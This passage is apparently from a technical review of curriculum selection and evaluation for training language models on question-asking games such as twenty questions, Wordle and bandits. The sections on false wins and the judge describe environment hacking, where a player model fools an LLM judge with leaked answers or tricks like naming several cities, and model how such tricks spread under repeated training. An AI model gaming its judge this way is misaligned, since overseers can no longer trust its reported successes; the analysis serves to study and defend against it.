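Here $n_k$ is the number of tasks drawn from the group so far and $s_k$ is the sum of their learning potentials. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Calculate every group's score and pick the group with the highest.
2. Draw a task at random from that group.
3. Play the task a fixed number of times and store the games.
4. Estimate the task's learning potential from those games, add it to $s_k$ and add 1 to $n_k$.

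The formula is undefined for a group with no draws, so in practice the algorithm has to try each group once first. After enough draws, the trainer builds a dataset from the stored games and trains the model on it. The same games are used to measure learning potential, so the measurement requires no extra games.

The bonus has a strong influence at this scale. After 250 draws spread evenly over three groups, it is $\sqrt{2\log 250/83.3}$, or about 0.36, for each group. If the groups' average learning potentials were 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, the rule would draw from them roughly 108, 80 and 62 times. With wider gaps, at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, it would draw about 131, 73 and 46 times. The rule therefore shifts practice towards the better groups but still draws often from the others. A constant smaller than 2 would favour the better groups more strongly, but with a greater risk of neglecting a group after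 a few unlucky draws.

### What the measure favours

The ratio behaves badly with the simplest kind of reward. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, a task that the model wins with probability $p$ has an average reward of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\nu = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This grows without limit as $p$ falls, so a task the model almost always fails gets the highest score. The variance, $p(1-p)$, is highest at a success rate of one half and falls to zero when $p$ is 0 or 1.

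Turn counts avoid the problem because a failure counts as 20 rather than 0. On a hopeless task the average is close to 20, so the denominator is large while the spread is small. If every win takes five turns, the learning potential is

$$\nu = \frac{15\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{20-15p}$$

| Share of games won | $\nu$ with win/lose reward | $\nu$ with turn counts | Variance of win/lose reward |
|---|---|---|---|
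| 0.5% | 14.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 4.4 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example the turn-count version peaks at 80%, so it favours tasks that the model usually wins. This is because fewer turns are better, and dividing by a low average turn count raises the score.

With only 20 games per task, the win/lose version would be less extreme than the formula suggests. A task that the model wins once in 200 games will usually produce no wins in 20, and the trainer would presumably score it as zero. Averaged over the possible results of 20 games, the score peaks at a success rate of around 10%. This is a reasonable target for Paprika, which needs only one win and one loss to make a pair, because 20 attempts at such a task produce both about 88% of the time. The case for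 aiming at 50% is stronger when the training method compares small groups of games.

Turn counts would have a different weakness if a trainer used them to choose among families. The bandit game always lasts the same number of turns, so its learning potential would always be zero. Wordle allows only six turns. If its wins took four turns, its learning potential could never exceed about 0.20, while that of twenty questions could reach 0.75. Expressing turns as a share of the limit wouldn't help, because learning potential is a ratio and is the same in any units.

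### The test on twenty questions

Tajwar and colleagues tested the curriculum only on twenty questions. They grouped the training topics by difficulty, using GPT-4o-mini's labels of easy (477), medium (726) or hard (296). In each of three training rounds, the algorithm selected 250 topics and the latest version of the model played each topic 20 times, for 15,000 games over the whole run. They then trained that version on the new games and used it as the DPO reference. The comparison runs did the same, but with 250 topics drawn uniformly from the full training set in each round.

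After three rounds, the curriculum was ahead by 1.4% in average success and by 3.3% in the share of topics the model found at least once in four tries, averaged over three random seeds. The first gain is close to what chance could produce. Each trained model played 1,468 test games, and luck in those games could change the difference between two three-seed averages by up to about one percentage point, not counting variation between training runs. The second gain is larger, but each run tested only 367 topics.

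Part of any gain could also come simply from more practice on hard topics. Drawing uniformly from all the topics gives an average of about 80 easy, 121 medium and 49 hard ones per round, whereas the upper confidence bound rule would give about 83 of each even if learning potential were the same in every group. A baseline with equal draws from the three groups would have separated the effect of this mix from the effect of measuring learning potential.

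The main limitation is that the experiment chose only among easy, medium and hard topics within one game. It did not test whether the method can choose between games such as Mastermind and customer service, or whether practice at one would improve performance more on the other eight families. Tajwar and colleagues present the method as a foundation for choosing among the many reinforcement learning tasks they expect for language models, but that use is untested. They also acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the quality of the groups. The topics GPT-4o-mini rates as hard may not be the ones that are hard for Llama.

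### Choosing single tasks by success rate

A trainer who can run more attempts can drop the groups and measure every task directly. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics questions in *LILO*, using the variance $p(1-p)$, which they call *learnability*. At each training step, their method draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model try each one eight times, and keeps the quarter with the highest learnability.

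Their theoretical argument is that a small update with step size $\beta$ improves the expected reward $J$ by at most about

$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\textstyle\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{:t})\big\|^2\Big]\;p(1-p)$$

The middle factor measures how strongly the probability of the model's answer responds to a change in its weights. The result is only an upper limit and depends on simplifying assumptions about correlations between tokens. It implies that questions with almost no variance can't teach much, but a question with even odds may also teach nothing.

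| Method | Training questions | Fewer steps to match the baseline's best | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH (competition problems) | 2.5 times | 19.1% → 21.8% |
| PPO | GSM8K (school problems) | 1.9 times | 51.1% → 53.2% |
| VinePPO | MATH | 3.2 times | 22.8% → 24.9% |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 3.3 times | 53.2% → 55.9% |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (mixed sources) | 1.5 times | 35.5% → 37.1% |

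VinePPO, a form of PPO, replaces the critic with many extra attempts. The speed-ups count training steps, which leaves out the time spent choosing questions. In the PPO runs, selection raised the sampling time from 20 to 80 seconds per step, but the update took 200 seconds, so the whole step was only 27% longer. In Paprika, playing the games takes longer than the update. If playing took all the time, four times as many attempts per step and 2.5 times fewer steps would mean 1.6 times as many games. Foster and colleagues reply that their method often levels off at a higher accuracy, which the baseline would not reach with extra samples. That is a fair point when accuracy matters more than the amount of sampling, but Paprika's curriculum is meant to reduce the number of games played.

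DAPO, a training system released in 2025, uses a simpler rule, discarding any question on which all the attempts succeed or all fail. The remaining groups of attempts are all useful, but the model must still play the discarded ones. At Llama's success rate in Mastermind, with eight attempts per code, the model would play about 200 games for each group worth keeping. *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each problem's difficulty from earlier attempts. It reports 57% less time overhead per training step than DAPO's filter, which is called dynamic sampling. Another approach, which Foster and colleagues attribute to the model Kimi k1.5, samples questions in proportion to $1-p$. This rule favours questions that the model never gets right, so it is a poor one for games unless something else removes the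 impossible ones.

The trainer must also decide how many times to play each task. Creus Castanyer and colleagues studied this in the game Snake with a fixed total of 6,144 episodes, enough for 192 updates with groups of 32 or 12 updates with groups of 512. Small groups did better with a suitable learning rate. On the easy version, raising the rate from one millionth to five millionths increased the final score with groups of 32 from 0.587 to 0.900, but even higher rates caused play to collapse. Such small groups wouldn't suit Mastermind, where a group of 32 games would include a win only about 15% of the time.

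### When variation is only luck

Foster and colleagues give a simple case in which learnability fails. A model guessing how a coin has just landed will be right half the time, so the question gets the maximum score, but practice will not improve its guesses.

Guessing games involve a good deal of this kind of luck. A player that has narrowed the secret to an orca or a dolphin, and has no good question left, may name the right one on turn 9 or turn 10 by chance. Paprika's turn counts include such differences, so some of the learning potential measured from them is noise. The problem is worse in the bandit game, where a sound final choice can be wrong because the payouts were misleading.

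*Ladders of Thought* (2026) measures progress more directly. A bandit rule chooses among difficulty levels, and its reward is the model's current accuracy on a level minus a moving average of its past accuracy there. A coin-flip question would score about zero on average, because accuracy on it never rises. However, measuring accuracy repeatedly means playing more games, and a real improvement may be hard to see in a small sample.

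A task that the model can learn may still not be worth learning. When Foster and colleagues applied their method to a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, they found many questions that it answered correctly only some of the time, but training on them barely improved its test accuracy. In the school-problem experiments, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and selecting questions did not change the ratio between them. A curriculum can raise scores on the practice tasks faster without helping the model generalise better.

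Earlier reinforcement learning researchers faced the same choice with mazes and simulated robots. Prioritized level replay returns to the game levels from which the agent seems to have the most left to learn, judged by the error in its value estimates. Automatic environment design adjusts the levels themselves, to train an agent that can handle levels it has never seen. These methods do not transfer easily to language models. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to use prioritized level replay for language model reasoning, which gave no improvement over PPO. They also found that the model overfitted severely when they kept a store of learnable questions and refreshed it only occasionally. This suggests that a curriculum for text games should keep drawing new secrets rather than replay a few promising ones.

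### Choosing among kinds of problem

The closest tests of choosing among different games come from single-answer puzzles. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DUMP*, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, both measure what the model can learn from a category of problems by the average size of its advantages, ignoring their sign. With one win in four attempts, the average size is 0.87. For a win/lose reward this equals

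$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which also peaks at one half. Trainers calculate the advantages anyway, so this signal requires no extra attempts.

However, the peak depends on how one averages the advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the average *square* of the advantages is 1 whenever the outcomes differ. Foster and colleagues use the square in their argument and conclude that the expected size of the update no longer depends on learnability under this version of GRPO. Groups with equal outcomes are still useless, but the claim that even odds are best has weaker support under this version than the formula suggests.

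DUMP uses almost the same upper confidence bound score as Paprika, with a window of the 300 most recent advantages for each data source. It then picks sources at random, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the highest. With the default setting, a source that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to supply the next problem. In one experiment, the sources were logic puzzles with 3 to 14 characters, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth. DUMP concentrated on small puzzles first and moved to larger ones as training progressed. A version that always took the highest score did worse on the largest puzzles, apparently because it settled on one source too early.

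Another experiment mixed 15 sources of logic problems, which makes it more like a choice among games. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 1.5. The DUMP paper reports that the average test reward rose from 0.90 to 1.17, but the 15 results it lists average only about 1.02. Rewards rose on nine sources, stayed the same on two and fell on four. Those four may matter to a trainer who wants a generally capable model, since a curriculum can raise the average while making the model worse at particular games.

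Chen and colleagues replace the upper confidence bound with a moving average, so old measurements gradually lose their influence:

$$Q_{t+1}(c) = \alpha\,r_t(c) + (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(c)$$

Here $r_t(c)$ is the latest average size of the advantages in category $c$, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the estimate changes. Updating the estimate is useful because a category becomes less informative as the model masters it. Paprika's score weights early and recent draws equally. This does no harm within a round, because the model is fixed, but the score would be misleading if the counts carried over to later rounds.

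They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on easier problems and tested them on harder ones. The table compares random choice with their curriculum.

| Test | 3B, random | 3B, curriculum | 7B, random | 7B, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 47.9% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 28.5% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D (inferring a rule) | 31.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 41.8% |
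| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 7.5% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 17.5% |

The smaller model gained on all four. For the larger one, random choice was slightly better on two. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 3B model's improvement there is less than one problem, though the relative gains look large. Random choice is evidently a respectable baseline, since a plausible fixed order from easy to hard did much worse for the 3B model on Countdown, at 32.1% on the harder problems.

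None of these rules accounts for whether practice on one task helps with another. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this in the survival game Craftax, where collecting materials early makes later goals possible. A language model estimates which goals are feasible now and which will be useful later, and these estimates guide the choice of what to practise. A similar rule for information-seeking might favour a game that teaches the model to rule out candidates, even if progress on that game is slow. But this would require knowing which games teach that skill, and a language model's estimate could be wrong.

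A game's influence on the model also depends on how long its episodes are, not just how many are played. *Odysseus* (2026) trains a model on several levels of a video game, and easier levels produce longer episodes because the player survives longer. Equal numbers of episodes would therefore give easy levels more of the update, so the trainers reweight them. In twenty questions, hard games get more of the update instead, because failed games use all 20 turns.

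### Generating new tasks

A curriculum can only choose from the tasks it has, and a model that keeps improving will eventually have nothing left to learn from them. Foster and colleagues saw this on the school problems, where they had to double the pool of candidates to keep finding questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. One response is to make harder tasks as the model improves.

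Some systems adjust existing games. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), a model reviews video of the players and picks their next map and difficulty. Its instructions are to raise the difficulty or change the map if the players win more than about 70% of the time, and to lower the difficulty or change the map if they win less than about 30%. A trainer could similarly adjust the length of the code in Mastermind or the size of the grid in Battleship.

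Other methods write new tasks, and *CrossEnv* (2026) describes several for agents that use websites and software tools. WebRL turns an agent's failures into new tasks and filters them by difficulty, while GenEnv and Tool-R0 develop the task generator alongside the agent so that the tasks match its current ability. *CrossEnv* itself builds tasks in which an agent must use information from one environment to act in another. Each task comes with a starting state, a reference sequence of actions and rules that a program can check. The reference sequence helps show that a task with a low success rate is hard rather than impossible.

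For games with hidden answers, it is much easier to write a new secret than a new family of games, which needs consistent rules, an environment that answers truthfully and a reliable judge. Tajwar and colleagues say that building their ten families took a lot of human effort even with a language model's help, and they suggest training a model to generate suitable tasks. A generator rewarded for tasks that the player wins half the time could meet that target with ambiguous clues or an environment that sometimes gives the answer away. Trainers would need to check separately that a player who asks good questions wins more often than one who guesses.

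## Do trained models ask better questions, or only score better?

Paprika's training raised the model's success rate by 47% of its original value, averaged over the ten families. More informative questions could explain this gain, but so could several other changes, and each explanation needs a separate test.

| Possible change | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| More informative questions | Measure each question's information gain against a list of possible answers |
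| Better use of the replies | Give both models the same finished conversation and ask for the answer |
| Fewer format errors | Count the games each model loses through badly formatted replies |
| Earlier guessing | Compare when each model guesses and how often it is wrong |
| Better knowledge of likely answers | Ask for the answer before the model has asked anything |
| Exploiting a faulty environment | Have people check the wins of both models |

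Tajwar and colleagues offer three main kinds of evidence about how the model plays: turn counts, three pairs of transcripts and a hand check of 200 wins. Better questions can't be the whole explanation for the higher scores, because the trained model also won more often in the cellular automata game, where the player sees all the evidence at the start and can't ask for more. In that game, it must have become better at working out the rule, correcting its mistakes or formatting its answers.

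### Fewer turns

The trained model used fewer turns on average in all nine game families where the number of turns can vary. Tajwar and colleagues take this as a sign that it chooses better actions, since a player who asks better yes-or-no questions should find the secret sooner. The inference is reasonable, but the training data favoured the fastest wins, so the model could also have learned to shorten its games by guessing earlier.

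The average number of turns also depends on how lost games are counted. Suppose every win takes 10 turns and every loss counts as 20, the turn limit. If the success rate rises from 40% to 59%, the average falls from 16 turns to 14.1, even though wins still take 10 turns.

Counting only the wins causes a different problem, seen in the results of *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024). They had Llama 2-Chat 7B play twenty questions with a list of eight candidates, and used the same model to work out how each question would split the list. They then trained it either with supervised fine-tuning on dialogues in which every question split the remaining candidates evenly, or with DPO on 55,000 pairs, each containing one question that split them evenly and one that was clearly worse. The last two columns of the table cover won games only.

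| Secrets | Training | Games won | Questions per win | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects in familiar categories | None | 56.7% | 7.1 | 0.34 |
| New objects in familiar categories | Fine-tuning | 46.6% | 4.6 | 0.41 |
| New objects in familiar categories | DPO | 68.9% | 5.2 | 0.45 |
| Celebrities | None | 71.1% | 7.6 | 0.35 |
| Celebrities | Fine-tuning | 46.7% | 5.5 | 0.39 |
| Celebrities | DPO | 72.2% | 5.1 | 0.47 |

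The fine-tuned model won fewer games, but it asked more informative questions and took fewer turns when it won. Turns per win alone would have made it look like the better player. DPO improved all three measures on the new objects. On celebrities, it reduced the number of questions per win by 2.5 but barely changed the success rate.

On a harder set with 29 candidates, DPO raised success from 17.2% to 31.0% while information gain fell from 0.31 to 0.28 bits. These percentages are consistent with five and nine wins in a test of only 29 games, so the mismatch between success and information gain may be due to chance.

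DPO also made the model guess more. On the new objects, the share of its questions about a single candidate rose from 47% to 60%. Its broader questions improved too, with their average information gain rising from 0.42 to 0.62 bits, and both changes shorten a game.

In a family of games such as murder mystery, where the player decides when to stop, shorter games are a good sign only if the success rate holds up. Huang and colleagues found that taking more turns predicted success more strongly as more facts were missing, because models that kept asking were more likely to find what they needed.

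### What the transcripts contain

Tajwar and colleagues show three pairs of games to illustrate the improvement. In the first, the secret is an orca. The trained player asks whether the animal is a mammal, whether it lives mainly on land and whether it lives in salt water, and names the orca on its ninth turn. One question is worthless because the player asks about a shark after learning that the animal is a mammal.

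The untrained player starts by asking about legs, flight, water, a backbone and gills, and doesn't ask about mammals until its seventh turn. After that turn, it knows the animal is a mammal that lives in water and eats fish. It then asks whether the animal bears live young, is a human, lives in oceans and is more than a metre long. It fails to identify the orca in any of its four attempts. Its opening is slower, but its larger fault is never asking about the few animals that still fit.

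The second secret is prime numbers. The trained player asks whether the concept exists in the physical world, and GPT-4o-mini replies no. The trained player then asks about abstract ideas, then mathematics, and wins on its eighth turn. The untrained player asks whether the concept exists in the real world, and GPT-4o-mini replies yes. The untrained player then spends its turns on weather, the sky and rocks. Some of those questions are poor regardless of that reply, since the player asks about rocks after learning that the thing can't be held in the hand. But much of the gap in this game comes from one word in the opening question and GPT-4o-mini's debatable "yes". The untrained player also lost its other three attempts, so that reply may not fully explain the loss.

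The third pair is a game of Wordle with the secret "toast". Both players open with "house" and learn that the o and the s are in the right places. The untrained player writes that it will keep both letters, then guesses "ports", which moves the s. Later it guesses "dots", which has only four letters. It considers "toast" in its reasoning but rejects it because it believes the t is in the wrong position. The trained player guesses "boost", "coast", "boast" and then "toast". Its fourth guess, "boast", was wasted because "boost" had already shown that the word contains no b. The two players differ mostly in how well they use the feedback.

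Three selected examples can't show how often any of this happens. They suggest that training changed several things at once, and only the first pair gives much support to the idea that the trained models ask better questions.

### Replies in the wrong format

Because a badly formatted reply loses the game in the six families that a program runs, even small error rates add up. If a model breaks the format in a fraction $e$ of its replies, the chance that it gets through $n$ replies without an error is

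$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 2% per reply, a model would lose 11% of six-turn games this way, and 35% of bandit games, which need 21 replies. If training cut the error rate to 0.2%, the model would lose only 4% of bandit games this way. A model that used to win 42% of bandit games would then win about 62% without choosing levers any better. Tajwar and colleagues report the same gain on bandit games when they leave those games out of training.

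The error rates in this example are invented, and Llama may have made few format errors to begin with. But Tajwar and colleagues don't report how many losses were due to format, before or after training. Training probably reduced format errors, because they removed every game with one from the training data. The program families also use the same tags around the reasoning and the answer, so a model trained on some families practises the format of the others.

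Format can't explain the gains in the four conversational families, which have no such rule. A related effect is possible in twenty questions, where each message is limited to 128 tokens. In the orca game, the untrained player begins each turn with a growing list of what it has learned, while the trained player asks its question without one. If the list grew long enough, the limit would cut off the untrained player's question.

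### Knowing which answers are likely

A model can also win by guessing what the task's writer probably had in mind. MediQ is a set of medical cases in which a model may ask for more information. Huang and colleagues found that a model with 30 billion parameters got roughly 60–70% of the cases right from the opening information alone, so a high score on MediQ is weak evidence that a model asks good questions.

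They designed their own tests to prevent this. For each problem, they create a separate task for every answer that fits the opening information. If the player knows only that an animal can swim, the candidates might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. A player that always says dolphin is then right in one task out of four. They also record *final sufficiency*, which is whether the replies leave only one possible answer, regardless of the player's final answer. A player that names the shark after learning that the animal has gills meets this standard, but one that guesses it correctly straight away does not.

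GPT-4o-mini produced both the training and the test secrets for twenty questions and guess my city, so a player could learn what kinds of secrets GPT-4o-mini tends to pick. This probably explains only a small part of the gain, because most of the gain remained when Tajwar and colleagues used LMRL-Gym's older secrets instead.

Murder mystery had no such outside test. The player's instructions warn that the culprit may be a witness or a background character, like the janitor in the Tokyo museum case. If GPT-4o-mini often wrote its stories this way, a player could win more often just by accusing the witness. Asking both models to name the culprit from the opening text alone would check for this.

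### False wins and false replies

Tajwar and colleagues call it *environment hacking* when the model that runs a game gives wrong replies or declares a win that the player hasn't earned. Neither of their two safeguards catches every case. In twenty questions, a program checks only the form of each reply, so a false yes can get through. In the printed orca game, GPT-4o-mini wrongly replies that the orca has gills. The untrained player carried on as if the reply had been no, but another player might have started guessing fish.

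The other safeguard is the judge, which sees only the secret and the player's latest message. That is enough to catch some obvious errors. If the secret is Apple and the player asks whether the company makes iPhones, the judge should reject the win. But a leaked answer can get past it, as in the Camagüey game, where the player even admitted in its message that it hadn't worked out the city. In guess my city, the judge is also supposed to reject a player that asks directly for the city's name, but it can't see whether the player did so in an earlier message.

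False wins are too rare to explain most of the improvement. Tajwar and colleagues found 3 in a hand-checked sample of 200, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.3%. If a model's success rate rose from 40% to 59% and 4.3% of the later wins were false, they would account for 2.5 of the 19 points. This assumes that false wins are about as common after training as in the sample, and the hand check didn't compare the model before and after training.

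False replies during the game could matter more, since the judge checks only reported wins and can't correct a loss caused by a false reply. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 931 yes-or-no questions that people had asked in a cooperative version of Battleship. People answered 92.5% correctly. GPT-4o-mini, the model that runs Paprika's conversational games, answered 52.5% correctly, little better than chance. Those questions require reading a grid, so it should do far better on simple factual questions, such as whether an orca is a mammal.

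Even a good answerer makes mistakes over a long game. For *AR-Bench*, a set of games that require a model to ask for missing information, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, checked the replies of Llama-3.1-405B on riddles and found 96% of them correct. If errors are independent, 56% of games with 20 replies would contain at least one. Grand and colleagues give a formula for the cost. If a reply is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and the true answer is yes with probability $p$, the expected information gain is

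$$H_b\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p\big) - H_b(\varepsilon)$$

where $H_b$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. A question that splits the candidates evenly is worth 1 bit with perfect replies, 0.76 bits when 4% are wrong and 0.53 bits when 10% are wrong. A noisy environment therefore reduces the advantage of a player that asks good questions.

### Why a live learner needs a better judge

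Paprika uses its judge to filter games that the model has already played. The untrained model had no practice at fooling the judge, so the false wins in the data are mostly accidents. Training on them may make false wins somewhat more common, but Paprika does not repeat the process.

When a model keeps playing during training, any trick that fools the judge is rewarded and becomes more common in the next round. Suppose a model uses a trick that always works in 1% of its games, while honest play wins 40% of the time. If the trainer keeps only the wins and the model learns to copy them exactly, the trick appears in 2.5% of games after one round. After five rounds it appears in about half of them, assuming honest play doesn't improve.

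The prompts suggest some possible tricks of this sort. The judge for guess my city checks whether a message names the right city, so a player might list several cities in each message. Researchers do train models against partners of this kind. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), Qwen3-14B answers questions from smaller Qwen3 models. A judge that read the whole conversation would catch leaks like the one about Camagüey. People would still need to check a sample of wins during training, because the rate of false wins can change as the player changes.

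### The ordinary-chat control

In the WildChat control, Llama got worse at every game after training on ordinary conversations. But the control used nearly six times as many conversations as the supervised stage of Paprika, so a single pass takes about 3,100 updates instead of about 540. If the model did collapse, the amount of training may have contributed as much as the content. WildChat also has none of the games' rules or answer formats, so the control can't show whether Paprika's gain comes from asking better questions or from familiarity with the games.

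A closer control would train Llama on the same number of Paprika's own games, correctly formatted but chosen regardless of who won. Any gain in that model would come from practice with the rules and format, and the difference between it and Paprika's model would come from learning from successful games.

It would also be useful to know how much instructions alone can raise scores. In *GuessingGame*, LLaMA-3.3 70B found the secret in 39.4% of games with open-ended questions. Its success rose to 80.0% when it had to avoid repeating types of question, and to 97.4% under a rule that allowed only open-ended ones. If a simple rule can raise success this much, training that gives a similar gain may have taught the model one simple habit. But on *AR-Bench*, human-written instructions made no difference to riddles or number guessing and lowered scores on detective cases.

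### Better questions without better play

Grand and colleagues improved a model's questions without changing anything else about its play. In their Battleship game, the player has up to 15 yes-or-no questions and 40 shots on an eight-by-eight grid. A program translates each question into code and runs it on many possible boards to calculate the question's information gain. Of Llama-4-Scout's questions, 18.5% were redundant, meaning the player could already have worked out the answer. GPT-4o's rate was 14.6%, while GPT-5 and the 42 human players rarely asked such questions.

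The experimenters then had each model propose up to ten questions and asked the one with the highest gain. Redundant questions fell to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 1.2% for GPT-4o. But the weaker models made little use of the better information. The targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, rose by only 0.021 to 0.026.

When a program also chose the shots and decided when to stop asking, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782. GPT-5 scored 0.716 without help. Paprika's version of Battleship has only shots and no questions, but these results apply fairly directly to its other games, where a model can succeed much more often by using replies better, and much better questions may hardly affect the score.

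*AR-Bench* is closer to Paprika's own games. It gives the player 25 rounds in each of three games: detective cases with five suspects, riddles solved with yes-or-no questions, and a number game like Mastermind in which no digit repeats. For the first two games, Zhou and colleagues wrote a list of key questions for each puzzle and measured how many of them the conversation could answer, separately from whether the player solved the puzzle. GPT-4o's conversations covered 44.0% of the key questions in the riddles and 51.2% in the detective cases, so its questions were a weakness. Different models given the same finished conversations also reached different conclusions, especially on the riddles.

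Zhou and colleagues looked at why models failed at the number game. Llama-3.1-8B, Paprika's starting model, misinterpreted the feedback in 78% of its failures and didn't finish testing where a digit belonged in 81%. A model with those faults could improve a great deal at Mastermind just by interpreting the replies correctly.

They also trained the same model on individual questions, labeling a question good if it raised the progress score and bad otherwise. After DPO on these labels, the model did worse than before on the riddles and the number game, and after supervised fine-tuning it solved none of the numbers. The recipe differs from Paprika's in several ways, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it less safe to assume that training on good questions produces a good player.

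Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained this Llama model to copy a program that tracks the probability of every possibility and asks the most informative question. Some versions copied only the program's actions, while others also wrote down the program's current beliefs before acting. In a game about hidden electronic circuits, copying the actions was enough to raise success from zero to 92%, because the replies contain most of the answer. In a film recommendation game, the player compares pairs of films, then must work out what the user would like best. Models that copied only the actions gathered much of the information but failed to turn it into a good recommendation. Writing down the beliefs helped substantially.

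Their experiment also gives the clearest evidence that the choice of questions matters. They kept the belief-tracking method the same and changed only how the program chose its questions. Models that learned from informative questions consistently did better than those that learned from random ones.

### How much of the gain is better inquiry?

In the four conversational families, most of Paprika's gain probably reflects better play. Format rules don't apply there, false wins seem too rare to explain it, and in two of the families most of the gain remained when the secrets changed. But better play includes well-timed guesses and sounder deductions as well as better questions, and the published results don't separate them. The conclusion is least certain for murder mystery, where a player could be exploiting how the stories are written.

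The case that trained models ask better questions is weaker for the six families that a program runs. Much of the gain could come from fewer format errors in the longer games, and from better reading of feedback in Wordle and Mastermind. In the cellular automata game, none of the gain can come from better questions. Better questions certainly don't account for the full 47% gain overall, but any estimate of their share would be a guess.

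Tajwar and colleagues released their model, code and training data, so other researchers could narrow this down with little extra work. In Wordle and Mastermind, a program can list the answers still possible after each reply and calculate exactly how informative each guess was. In twenty questions, researchers would have to estimate this, but *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) points out that yes-or-no replies make the estimate fairly efficient. Researchers could also have one model ask the first ten questions and the other finish the game. If the untrained model won more often after the trained model's first ten questions than after its own, the improvement would be due to the trained model's questions.

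## Do the strategies carry over to games the model has never played?

Paprika's model won more often with secrets it had never seen, but in games it had practised. New answers in a known game are the mildest kind of novelty. A new game with a similar structure is a bigger change, as when a model trained on Wordle plays Mastermind. A game with a different structure is a bigger change still, as when a model that has practised only word games and grids has to find the best lever of a bandit. Some studies test several of these steps. *Odysseus* trains a model on five levels of Super Mario Land, then tests it on new positions from those levels, on the game's other levels and on another Mario game. It reports gains on all three tests, though even the other Mario game is similar to the one used in training.

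### Leaving one family out

For their main test of transfer, Tajwar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on nine families of games, then tested it on a tenth without further training. The success rate rose in all six held-out families for which they show results, though the gain on Mastermind was minimal. The paper gives exact rates in the text only for the bandit and shows the rest in a chart. Tajwar and colleagues don't expect the training to help with every new family, and they say it could even hurt performance on some.

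On the bandit, success rose from 42.25% before training to 62.25% after. The test has five buttons, so a blind guess is right 20% of the time. Each model played 400 games, four for each of 100 sets of hidden payouts. Luck in the test games gives the difference a standard error of about 3.5 points, or 7 if the four games with the same payouts always had the same result, so a 20-point gain is too large to be explained by that luck. This calculation leaves out differences between training runs. Paprika's main results average three runs, but the description of these tests mentions no repeated runs.

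A player could press each button four times, regardless of the results, and then name the one that paid most often. With these payouts, that player would be right about 76% of the time, breaking ties at random. Even after its gain, the trained model did worse than this. It may have improved just by trying every button and counting more accurately, which is useful but falls short of a general strategy for exploring.

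All 400 games used the same scenario and button names. This is a weakness, because misleading labels alone ruined Qwen3's play in Semantic Bandits. Tajwar and colleagues also tested Paprika on the standard bandit, which counts the reward lost on every pull. Paprika did better than the untrained model when there were few arms, but the advantage disappeared as the number of arms grew. A good method of exploring should help more when there are more arms to explore.

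For other families, the difficulty of the test depends on which games remain in the training data. A model tested on guess my city has still learned from 6,257 winning games of twenty questions, about 43% of the wins left in its training set. A stricter test would remove both families from training. The bandit has no similar game in the training data, so it gives the best evidence of transfer to a different kind of game, even though it has only one test scenario.

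The families also differ in how much training data they contribute. Leaving out twenty questions removes 36% of the winning games the model trains on, while leaving out the bandit removes less than 4%. So if the model does worse on twenty questions after leave-one-out training than after full training, some of the gap could come from having less training data.

The model improved little at Mastermind even though Wordle stayed in the training set. This counts against the idea that similar games always help each other, but the result is hard to interpret. A player that misreads the feedback, as Llama often did in *AR-Bench*'s number game, can choose better guesses and still lose. The model did better on an easier test. After training on all ten families, including five-letter Wordle, it played a ten-turn version with words of four letters or six to ten letters. It beat the untrained model over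 1,000 words, averaged over three training runs. Tajwar and colleagues call this a new family, though it is closer to a known game with new settings.

Every one of these results comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model.

### Practising only twenty questions

If a few strategies account for most of the transfer, practice at one well-chosen game might be enough. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* comes close to testing this by training Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on twenty questions alone, then testing them on three of Paprika's other families. Training began with supervised fine-tuning on successful questions from Gemini 2.0 Flash and continued with live reinforcement learning on 1,000 secrets.

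They compared two rewards. StarPO, the whole-episode method from *RAGEN*, gives every turn the same credit for the outcome. ΔBelief-RL adds a reward for each turn that raises the log-probability of the true secret. *CIGPO* does this too, but ΔBelief-RL uses the player's own changing beliefs instead of a frozen copy's and doesn't penalise turns that lower the log-probability. The table shows ΔBelief-RL's lead over StarPO in single-attempt success rate, in percentage points.

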